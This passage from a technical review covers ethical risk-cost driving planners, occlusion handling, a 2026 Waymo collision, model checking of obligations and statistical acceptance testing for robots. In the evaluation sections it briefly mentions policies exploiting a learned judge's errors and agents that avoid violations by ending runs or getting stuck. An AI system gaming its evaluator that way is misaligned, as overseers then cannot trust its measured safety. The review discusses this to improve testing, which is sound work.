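In this design, by the time every action leads to a collision, a planner with no ethical rules has already chosen the car's speed, which largely determines how badly the collision will hurt someone. The Ethical Decision Head has the same weakness, because it takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. De Moura and colleagues reply that such situations will occur however good the car is, and a planner does need a way to handle them. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner handles them with the same risk costs that it uses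 for ordinary driving, so it can also lower those costs by slowing down beforehand.

### Learning to drive within a risk budget

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) brought these risk costs into reinforcement learning. Its agent, EthicAR, learns to maximise a driving reward while keeping the expected cumulative risk cost within a budget. The reward covers speed, progress and smoothness. It also adds 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the budget, and an LSTM gives the agent a memory of recent observations.

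The agent chooses a target speed, a target sideways position and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them, instead of steering or braking directly. A path planner turns these targets into a smooth curve, and two conventional controllers, one for speed and one for steering, follow it. This division leaves less for the agent to learn and keeps the car's movements comfortable.

To calculate the risk cost, Li and Okhrin first check whether the car's planned outline would overlap another road user's expected outline. If it wouldn't, the collision probability is zero. If it would, they set

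$$P = e^{-D^2/2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two positions, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. A distance of 1 gives 0.61, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. This is a useful danger score, but a poor estimate of probability. If the expected paths miss each other by a few centimetres, the score is zero even when nobody can predict the pedestrian's path that precisely. If the expected positions coincide, the score is 1 however uncertain the prediction is.

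The risk to each party is $P$ multiplied by Geisslinger and colleagues' harm estimate. The cost is the sum of the Bayes, equality and maximin costs, each weighted by 3.33. There is no responsibility discount and no maximum acceptable risk for an individual. For comparison, a selfish version of the agent counts only the risk to its own car.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so an agent that replayed its experiences at random would seldom learn from them. Li and Okhrin replay an experience more often if the agent predicted its reward or cost badly. With a reward error $\delta_r$ and a cost error $\delta_c$, its priority is

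$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,|\delta_r| + \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,|\delta_c|,$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio $\delta_r/\delta_c$, kept between 0.2 and 5. The larger error therefore gets the larger weight. Suppose an ordinary moment has a reward error of 0.1 and a cost error of 0.01, while a near miss has errors of 0.1 and 1. Their priorities are 0.085 and 0.85, so the agent replays the near miss up to ten times as often. Once it can predict the cost of such near misses accurately, their priority falls.

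Li and Okhrin trained the agent in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios that Waymo, a driverless car company, had recorded in six US cities. Training lasted 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 42 hours of driving. They tested the agent on 75 new scenarios and compared it with agents that lacked the weighted replay, the LSTM or the budget. One version of the agent without a budget subtracted the risk cost from its reward, and the standard version ignored the cost. The table gives the average risks and their standard deviations under the strictest budget, 0.6. Unless labelled otherwise, all the agents except the standard one use the ethical cost.

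| Agent | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no risk cost | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Risk cost in the reward, no budget | 0.045 ± 0.015 | 0.158 ± 0.135 |
| Budget, no LSTM | 0.046 ± 0.023 | 0.213 ± 0.193 |
| Budget, no weighted replay | 0.049 ± 0.020 | 0.165 ± 0.135 |
| EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| EthicAR | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |

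EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% and the risk to its own car by 65% compared with the standard agent. Tightening the budget from 1.0 to 0.75 and then to 0.6 lowered the risk to others each time. In one scenario, the standard agent tried to pass a cyclist on a narrow road beside a queue of oncoming traffic, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

Li and Okhrin's conclusion that protecting others also protects the car itself holds for the two stricter budgets. At a budget of 1.0, however, the selfish version had the lower risk to its own car (0.025 against 0.031). The same budget isn't equally strict for both versions, because their costs are defined differently. "Others" combines drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, so the results don't show how much the people most at risk benefited. The cost treats all road users equally, although Li and Okhrin note that designers could give pedestrians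 and cyclists more weight.

The agent's observations are a bigger limitation when a pedestrian is hidden. It receives the relative positions and velocities of the eight nearest vehicles and of up to four pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Okhrin assume that a reliable perception system supplies this information. The agent therefore gets no signal that a van is blocking its view, and it can't distinguish an empty pavement from one it can't see. Its LSTM could in principle retain the position of someone who had walked behind the van, but training does little to reward this because the assumed perception system keeps supplying that position. Anyone the recording car never detected is missing from the data, so the agent receives no penalty for driving fast past them.

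### Planning for people no sensor has detected

One remedy is for the planner to add a phantom pedestrian, an imaginary person placed where someone could be hiding. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) restricts phantom vehicles to hidden stretches of lane. Because pedestrians can be anywhere, it works backwards from the car's route and keeps only the hidden places from which a pedestrian could reach that route.

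The Bayes cost is an average risk, so adding phantoms can distort it. If eight phantoms, each at almost no risk, were counted along with the passenger and cyclist, the average would fall to about a fifth, although the two real people would be in just as much danger. The planner would then give their safety less weight against speed and comfort. Summing the risks instead of averaging them would avoid this problem.

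Another approach is to plan for every person who could be hidden from view. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) calculates everywhere a hidden road user could reach from any starting position and speed within set limits. The planner proceeds only while it has a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids all those places. In three simulated intersections with blocked views, this method prevented every collision and still let the car keep moving.

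The planner can narrow the set by remembering what it has seen. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) updates the set $H_t$ of possible hidden positions as

$$H_{t+1} = \mathcal{R}(H_t) \setminus F_{t+1},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(H_t)$ contains everywhere that people in $H_t$ could have moved and $F_{t+1}$ is the area the car can now see to be free. A shield updates its belief support in the same way. Suppose a strip 10 m long behind a row of vans is open only at its ends, and the car saw that it was empty one second ago. If people run at no more than 3 m/s, they can have entered at most 3 m from each end, so the middle 4 m must still be empty. A planner that used only the current view would treat the whole strip as dangerous. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that rely mainly on the current blind area.

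Learned models can estimate how likely a hidden road user is to be in each position. *Don't double it* (2026) predicts whether hidden areas contain cars, pedestrians or bicycles. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) addresses road users who disappear from view. In one example, an existing driving model, SparseDrive, stops tracking a road user who has gone behind a vehicle and plans a path that crosses theirs. The paper's own model keeps estimating where the person is and leaves more room.

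A POMDP planner can also plan to get a better view. Its hidden state includes whether someone is hidden by the van, and its observation model specifies what the sensors can see from each position. Suppose the sensor is 2 m out from the van's side. From 10 m back from the van's front end, it can see only 20 cm into the space in front of the van, measured 1 m past the front end. From 4 m back, it can see 50 cm. Approaching slowly lets the car get this better view while it can still stop, and moving farther out from the van also improves the view. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes such choices as active perception.

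In *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments*, Tas (2023) adds explicit rewards for information to a POMDP planner. Tas developed a second planner that postpones a decision while uncertainty is high and keeps available a fallback manoeuvre whose chance of failure is within a set limit.

### A safe speed past a parked van

How slowly a car should go depends on how far away a person is when they first become visible. At speed $v$, the car covers $vt_r$ during its reaction time $t_r$ and $v^2/(2a)$ while braking with deceleration $a$. To stop within the sight distance $d$, it needs

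$$vt_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le -at_r + \sqrt{a^2t_r^2 + 2ad}.$$

The table assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Sight distance | Reaction time 0.5 s | Reaction time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 33 km/h |

As the car reaches the front of the van, the sight distance shrinks almost to zero, because someone could step out right next to the bumper. A planner that applied the formula literally would therefore never pass the van.

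The gap between the car and the van solves this problem. Someone moving at speed $w$ takes $c/w$ seconds to cross a gap of width $c$. If the car is too close to stop when they appear, it can instead keep going and pass before they reach its path. At least one of these options always works if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in $c/w$ seconds:

$$vt_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le v\,\frac{c}{w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le 2a\left(\frac{c}{w} - t_r\right).$$

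The next table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

| Gap | Person walking at 1.5 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8 km/h | No safe speed |
| 1.5 m | 25 km/h | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 42 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 3 m | 76 km/h | 25 km/h |

Widening the gap from 2 m to 3 m triples the safe speed past a possible runner. On a narrow street with a gap of 1 m, the car can protect a walker by driving past very slowly, but no speed protects a runner. Driving at these speeds only prevents the front of the car from hitting someone. A person could still run into its side, and a stricter formula would include the car's length.

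### A child between queued cars

On 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. The child reported minor injuries.

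Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison favours the car's reactions, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached at 17 mph, as the car did.

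Braking equally hard over the same distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed. By this rough calculation, a car that began braking at the same point from $\sqrt{17^2-6^2} \approx 16$ mph, rather than 17 mph, would have stopped just short of the child. The speeds are approximate and she might have moved differently, but a slightly slower approach could have prevented the collision.

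The US road safety regulator raised a similar question when it opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution, given that it was near a school during drop-off hours with children present (NHTSA, 2026). The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause as of its March account.

Tracking hidden people can also fail when they start inside a vehicle, as the child in this case did. If sensors had shown the street between the queued vehicles to be empty a moment earlier, a planner could have ruled out a pedestrian there because nobody would have had time to walk in. The planner therefore has to include people inside stopped vehicles among the possible hidden people, especially outside a school.

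The responsibility discount is also a problem here, because a planner that treated crossing between vehicles as a violation would give the child's safety less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is hard to judge, since someone might run into the road carelessly or because somebody is chasing them. Their harm model excludes age, which sensibly guards against valuing some lives more than others. But if age were also excluded when judging responsibility, the planner would be prevented from holding a nine-year-old less responsible than an adult.

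### Worst cases and probabilities

A worst-case planner acts as if someone is behind the van, so it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that is. The usual objection is that it brakes too often for people who aren't there. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly object that fixed safety filters can cause premature braking and excessive yielding at junctions without signals. Stopping can also be unsafe, because other vehicles may hit the stationary car.

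Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, reply that a planner can keep the guarantee and still be less cautious. Their method tracks where hidden road users could be and plans a tree of possible futures. In one branch somebody appears and the car brakes, and in another the view clears and the car continues. The car only has to choose a next move that keeps every branch safe, so it doesn't have to slow down yet for a danger it will be able to rule out while it can still stop. They demonstrated this in one challenging simulated scenario. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the limits of people's movement, such as whether the fastest pedestrian walks or runs.

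A probabilistic planner multiplies the phantom's risk by the probability $q$ that a person is there, giving $R = qpH$, so it can pass vans on an industrial road at night faster than vans outside a school. But a small $q$ makes almost any speed look acceptable. If someone steps out on one pass in a million and each car passes 200 parked vehicles a day, a fleet of 3,000 cars will meet 219 such people a year. The planner also needs a reliable estimate of $q$ for people its sensors have not detected.

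Worst-case limits are easier to justify where the car can meet them by slowing down slightly or moving over. Where no speed would be safe if someone ran out, the designers have to choose between accepting some risk and taking another street. The probability of someone running out can inform that choice, provided the designers also set a maximum risk for each pass, so that low risk on many empty streets can't offset a reckless pass outside a school.

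*OnCue* (2026) tested five planners in simulated encounters with hidden road users. Three were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for adjusting speed to the traffic ahead. There were two sets of tests. Judging by their names, reacting promptly is enough in the "reactive" set, while the "anticipatory" set requires slowing down before the pedestrian appears. The table shows how often each planner hit a pedestrian.

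| Planner | Reactive (59 tests) | Anticipatory (16 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, basic | 28.8% | 87.5% |
| IDM, conservative | 0% | 0% |
| IDM, occlusion-aware | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| PDM-Closed | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| LatentDriver | 57.6% | 50.0% |

When the basic planner could see through the obstructions, its collision rate fell to about 5% in the reactive tests and 31% in the anticipatory ones, so the blocked view caused most of its collisions. LatentDriver did almost as badly with a clear view as with a blocked one, which suggests a more general weakness.

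The conservative planner's perfect score depended partly on timing. In these tests, the pedestrian started crossing at a fixed time, so a slow car could arrive after they had crossed. When the pedestrian started crossing as the car reached a particular position and speed, the conservative planner's car hit the pedestrian in 3.4% of the reactive tests and 12.5% of the anticipatory ones.

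## Checking the planner and stating what is guaranteed

The conservative driving planner passed all 16 tests, but it could fail when the pedestrian's timing changed. Anyone deciding whether to accept a finished planner therefore needs to know what supports its makers' claims. A claim such as "the robot never enters the storage room" could rest on a proof, a calculation or 16 test runs that succeeded by chance.

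| Claim | Evidence it needs | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability one under a model: "it never enters the storage room" | A proof that covers every possible move and reading | The model includes every move that can really happen |
| Bounded probability: "the risk per shift is at most 1%" | A calculation for the finished policy, including its memory | The model's probabilities match the building |
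| Expected cost within budget: "it misses at most 0.1 loads per shift on average" | An exact evaluation of the finished policy, or enough complete runs for a confidence interval | The recorded cost includes breaches the robot didn't notice |
| Convergence in the limit: "training finds the best compliant policy" | A theorem about the learning algorithm | Training ran long enough |
| No breach in tests: "300 runs without a breach" | Independent runs of the final version, with the true state recorded | Daily use resembles the tests |

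The rows are not ranked by trustworthiness. A proof that leaves out a sideways slip does not protect against it, while tests in the real corridor would probably expose it. A convergence theorem helps least with acceptance, because it describes the algorithm rather than the policy the clinic would install. The clinic study's claim of guaranteed compliance fits none of the rows, because it relies on an automaton that detects breaches rather than a check of the trained policy.

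### Obligations that a program can check

Given a model of the environment and a finished policy, a program can calculate how likely the policy is to comply with a rule. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas built such a check for ethical rules in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, and its fastest route crosses a children's playground. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.7.

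They write the rule in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches probabilities to temporal formulas:

$$P_{\ge 0.75}[\Box\,\neg\text{playground}].$$

A policy satisfies this formula if it has at least a 75% chance of never entering the playground.

The obligation comes from a logic called expected act utilitarianism. The formula $\otimes[\alpha\ \text{s-stit}: A]$ means that agent $\alpha$ ought to follow a strategy that ensures $A$. It holds exactly when $A$ is true under every strategy with the highest expected utility. In one example, an agent has two actions. The first leads to outcomes worth 10 and 5 with equal probability, so its expected value is 7.5. The second is worth at most 7. A statement $B$ is true in both outcomes of the first action, so the agent ought to ensure $B$.

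In this logic, what the drone ought to do therefore depends on its reward. If the designers reward it only for speed, it has no obligation to avoid the playground. The designers make the ethical judgement when they write down the obligation they want and check whether the reward produces it. If it does, the reward agrees with the obligation, but the obligation itself may still be a bad one.

The algorithm computes the optimal policy and deletes every action the policy doesn't choose. This leaves a Markov chain, a model in which chance alone determines the next state. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates how likely the chain is to satisfy the formula and compares the result with the threshold.

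If several policies are optimal, the algorithm checks only one, although the definition requires all of them to comply. The policy it checks is one that a perfect learner would find, so to check a delivered planner, the tester has to build the Markov chain from that planner's own choices.

In the largest test, a cart balanced a pole in a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Each reported check of an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds. The model was a table built from recorded runs, so the results apply to that approximation of the cart.

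The same tool can check behaviour after a breach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone off course and checked from there whether it ought to return to the start. For the clinic, a tester could start the model inside the storage room and calculate how likely the robot is to leave within five moves.

### Repairing a policy that fails

When the optimal policy breaks the rule, the designers can adjust the policy directly without changing the reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas calculate how a small change in each action's probability would affect compliance and expected utility. They tried three ways of using this information on the drone.

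| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | Near 0 | 142 |
| Best compliant mixture of the safest and highest-utility policies | Near 1 | About 110 |
| Improve compliance and utility together | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Improve compliance below the threshold, utility above it | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The last method keeps crossing the threshold in both directions, so a tester has to check the exact version the designers keep. The threshold also lets the drone fly over the playground on one trip in four, although the best policy could avoid it with probability 0.998. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that a real threshold should come from a risk analysis.

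They also trained agents on 24 random grids while a shield blocked forbidden actions. Agents that followed only the reward would have complied less than 20% of the time without the shield. The repair method raised average compliance, but the average levelled out below the required threshold. This shortfall weakens their suggestion that designers could remove the shield after such training.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), Alena Makarova and Abbas present an algorithm that starts with a compliant policy and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it considers only actions from which the probability of satisfying the formula is at least the threshold $\lambda$, and it switches if one of them increases the reward. They state a theorem that this ends in a local optimum, meaning a compliant policy that no single permitted change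 can improve. Adding random choices helps the algorithm escape poor local optima, but on a six-state robot problem with a hazard to avoid, it still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The printed algorithm has a gap because it checks each state's probability of success against $\lambda$ separately. Suppose a robot must reach the front desk with probability at least $\lambda = 0.85$. Its first move takes it to a hallway with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it permanently stuck. From the hallway it always reaches the desk, so its overall chance is 0.9. The algorithm may replace the hallway action with a more rewarding one that reaches the desk with probability 0.85, which passes the check but lowers the overall chance to 0.765. The proof's claim that every update preserves compliance is therefore wrong for the algorithm as printed, and the designers should run the final policy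 through a model checker.

### When the policy has memory

Both algorithms assume that the agent sees its state and has no memory. Memory would have helped even the drone. In one variant, it could cross the playground if it first visited a checkpoint for a cargo inspection. The policy that visited the checkpoint scored under 40, because without memory the drone couldn't switch to the faster route afterwards.

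A robot with a hidden state chooses its actions from its memory and its latest reading. The tester can still calculate what will happen, because the tester's model contains the true state. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for controllers with a fixed number of memory nodes. Suppose the true state is $s$, the memory node is $n$ and the reading is $z$. The probability of moving to state $s'$ and node $n'$ is

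$$\eta(n' \mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\,T(s,a,s'),$$

where $\delta$ gives the probability of each action and $\eta$ the probability of each memory update. The pairs of states and nodes form a Markov chain, which Storm can analyse. In the clinic, 16 cells, two possible bin contents, three automaton states and three memory nodes make only 288 combinations.

Checking one fixed controller also avoids the problem of finding the best possible policy, which is undecidable. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) notes that algorithms for that problem look for good policies or prove bounds instead.

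A recurrent network is harder to check, because its memory consists of real numbers that can take infinitely many values. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) extracted a policy from the network and verified that instead. Hudák and colleagues do the same on larger problems by training a network, recording its decisions and building a small controller that imitates them. The controllers in the table have three memory nodes, and higher values are better. For interception and the drone, the values are probabilities of success.

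| Task | States | Network, simulated | Controller, calculated | Earlier planner, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| Rock collecting | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| Interception | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The network usually performs nearly as well as the controller it imitates, but the guarantee covers only the controller. A clinic that wants the guarantee has to install the controller instead of the network. The network's perfect score in interception came from simulated runs, which can't rule out a small failure rate.

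A tester may not need to imitate Li and colleagues' network, because it would be possible to compute the network's top-ranked move for every input that can occur. The network reads only the last five observations and three automaton states, and has no other memory. The virtual office has 13 possible readings, which gives 371,293 possible sequences of five observations, before counting the automaton states.

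Designers who doubt their model can check the controller on many versions of it and report the worst result. Hudák and colleagues did this with sets of 140 to 12,000 models. For continuous positions and movements, *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) introduces a certificate that links each memory value to the true states compatible with it and identifies the memory values from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

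Many tools for verifying neural networks check only one decision at a time. They can prove, for example, that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor error within a set limit. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can pass such checks at every step and still break a rule because errors build up over time. They list recurrent policies, inaccurate models and rare events among the open problems.

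### What a clean test record proves

Testing needs no model of the building. If the true breach rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A planner with a higher breach rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
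|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If each run is an eight-hour shift, one robot would need 27 years of continuous operation to complete 30,000 runs. The bound for 300 shifts still allows a breach rate of 1% per shift. At that rate, a robot working one shift a day would have a 97% chance of at least one breach in a year.

The runs have to include situations where the rule applies. The clinic's bin holds hazardous waste on one visit in ten, so 300 visits include only about 30 hazardous loads. If the robot handles all 30 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5% per hazardous load. Testers can get more evidence from the same number of visits by putting a hazardous load in the bin before each one.

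The tests also have to be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, notes that each job within a run depends on what earlier jobs left behind, so treating jobs as independent understates the uncertainty. If 300 clean visits came from three long shifts and the tester counts each shift as a single test, the upper bound is 63% per shift. Claims about new objects require tests on many objects, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) observes. Three hundred clean tests on ten randomly chosen types of specimen container leave an upper bound of about 26% on the share of types that the robot would mishandle.

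Testers must fix the number of runs in advance and count every attempt. A planner with a 1% breach rate has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a breach. If its developers submit ten versions with the same breach rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Simulation can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes importance sampling, in which testers simulate more of the conditions that cause failures and then reweight the results. Testers can then estimate how often rare breaches occur using fewer runs, but only if they know how common those conditions are in practice.

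### When the figure no longer applies

A test result applies only to the policy, sensors and kind of environment that were tested. Retraining the policy can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations it used to handle well. A new camera produces different errors, and refurbishing a hallway can make two rooms look alike. *Physical AI* adds that changing how often the robot acts, or how many past observations it uses, also changes the system under test. After any such change, the mathematics still holds, but only for the system as it was before.

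In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a good result can fail. They treated trained policies as black boxes and ran each one 10,000 times per setting. A run failed if the agent didn't complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. An agent passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was below 5%, at 90% confidence across nine noise settings.

| Robot and training | Task failed | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Result |
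|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reward and safety budget | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Car, reward and safety budget | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Car, reward only | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Four-legged robot, reward only | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |

The car trained with a safety budget would have passed separate tests of task completion and safety, but it failed the combined test. GS and colleagues combine the two because an agent can avoid all safety violations by ending every run immediately. The safety budget allowed 100 cost units per run, so a "safe" run could still contain many small violations. To test a hard rule, the tester would have to set the budget to zero.

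The point robot passed without noise, and it also passed when the testers disturbed its actions, failing 3.0% of the time. When they added the same level of noise to its sensors as well, it failed 68% of the time, so a clinic that replaced a sensor could not rely on the earlier result.

Some changes to a robot's surroundings are less obvious, such as a new glass cabinet. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) tests how robots cope with a mirror, using matched layouts to make the mirror's effect clear. A tester could do the same in the clinic by running identical deliveries before and after staff install the cabinet.

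### What conformal methods add

A count of clean runs gives one figure for the whole planner, whereas conformal prediction bounds the error of each prediction the planner makes, with a chosen probability. Suppose a robot predicts where a person will be in one second. The tester collects 99 past predictions and sorts their errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 0.8 m, the next error will be at most 0.8 m with probability at least 95%, so the robot can keep an extra 0.8 m from the person. The method works for any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

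*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies such margins to rules written in signal temporal logic. In this logic, a trajectory has a positive score if it satisfies the rule and a negative score if it breaks the rule. The monitor takes the lowest score among all trajectories within the margin and triggers a safety override if that score is negative.

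The 95% figure requires the new case to come from the same conditions as the 99 old ones. More precisely, all 100 must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The figure is also an average over cases, so the margin could hold for 99% of adults but far fewer children if children were rare in the data. A robot that makes 100 predictions per run needs a margin based on the largest error in each past run, because a 5% chance of exceeding the margin on each prediction adds up over the run.

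If conditions change by no more than a known amount, the designers can enlarge the margin. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small amount of data from the new setting to give more weight to the old cases that resemble it. Neither method helps with a change that nobody has measured.

A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. *Physical AI* describes KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several actions and a conformal test discards the unlikely ones. The robot acts if one remains and asks a person if several do. In the clinic, the robot could apply a similar test to the labels "hazardous" and "harmless" for a load and call the nurse whenever both remained.

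### What to measure besides reward

A tester should count breaches of each rule separately and record how often each rule applied. A single score can hide important differences. In a bowl-stacking task examined in *SPECOLA* (2026), six failures by one policy all received a score of 15. In one, the bowls were upright but the robot's arms had not returned to their starting position. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

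Testers need the true state to count breaches that the robot didn't detect. With the imperfect waste sensor from the earlier example, a robot that acts on its readings leaves behind 10 of every 100 hazardous loads, and its log records no breach. The testers therefore need to know what is in each bin, and they need cameras or markers to measure the robot's real position. A simulator provides both kinds of information. The robot must not receive this information during the test, because it would make the planning problem easier.

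A learned judge cannot safely replace the true state. *Physical AI* reports that one model for judging success from video had 99% balanced accuracy on its training data but 62% on new first-person videos. The survey also warns against using the same judge for both the training reward and the final evaluation, because the policy may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Testers should count refusals to move separately and record how long people waited because of them. In the maze experiment described earlier, the shield with the fewest failures left the robot stuck in 80% of runs. Testers should also record whether the robot stopped somewhere harmless or blocked a doorway, and how often a person had to rescue it. If a run succeeds only because a nurse pushes the robot out of the way, it counts as an assisted success.

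To test how a robot behaves after a breach, testers have to let the run continue. *LEAF* (2026) studies whether robots notice and fix their own failures. In six of its 40 tasks, the robot continues from the disturbed scene, while in the other 34 the testers reset the scene before each retry. Continuing from the disturbed scene is closer to what a clinic needs. A clinic's testers could place the robot in the storage room and record whether it recognises the breach, leaves, reports to the desk and resumes its work.

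To guarantee a bound on an average, such as missed loads per shift, testers also need a limit on how bad one run can be. In one of GS and colleagues' noise tests, the agent's average reward was 21.6, but the guaranteed lower bound on that average was −278. The calculation implies that total reward could vary by 20,000 points between runs, so the bound was uninformative even after 10,000 runs.

### Monitors after acceptance

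While the robot is working, a monitor can check whether the assumptions behind its acceptance still hold. Suppose the clinic's model gives each move a one in ten chance of slipping. About 20 slips in 200 moves would be normal, but 35 would be more than three standard deviations above that and would suggest worn wheels or a wet floor. The clinic should then withdraw the calculated risk figures until someone has found the cause. It should do the same after any reading that has zero probability under the model.

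A second kind of monitor tracks the rules themselves, using the same automata as the planner. It can report that a disposal duty is due or a deadline has passed. If it gets its labels from the planner's waste sensor, the clinic also needs the random bin checks described earlier.

The robot also needs time to respond and a safe action to take. *Physical AI* notes that detecting a problem doesn't prevent harm if the robot can't act on it in time, and that reaching a safe state doesn't complete the task. Stopping and calling for help is usually enough for a clinic robot, but not for a car in fast traffic.

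### Safety standards

*Physical AI* lists international standards that apply to robots according to their use. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers industrial robots, and ISO 10218-2:2025 covers their applications. ISO/TS 15066:2016 deals with industrial robots that work alongside people, and ISO 13482:2014 with personal-care robots. The requirements for a clinic robot depend on its intended use and hazards.

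One approach in these standards for robots that share space with people is to keep a protective distance that allows for movement, reaction time, stopping time and measurement error. In a simplified example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is approaching at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.3 seconds and then needs 0.5 seconds and 0.25 m to stop. In that time the person covers 1.28 m and the robot 0.55 m. With 0.2 m added for measurement error, the robot has to start reacting when they are about 2 m apart. If a learned planner takes 0.2 seconds longer to respond, the required distance grows by about half a metre.

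The other approach limits the force or pressure of any contact. Both give a tester a definite quantity to measure, whatever algorithm chose the movement. A shield, a verified controller or a good test record can support an application for conformity, but *Physical AI* stresses that the assessment has to cover the complete system under its operating conditions. A robot could meet every limit on distance and force and still leave infectious waste in a hallway, so the clinic has to write and test its own acceptance criteria for the rule against doing so.
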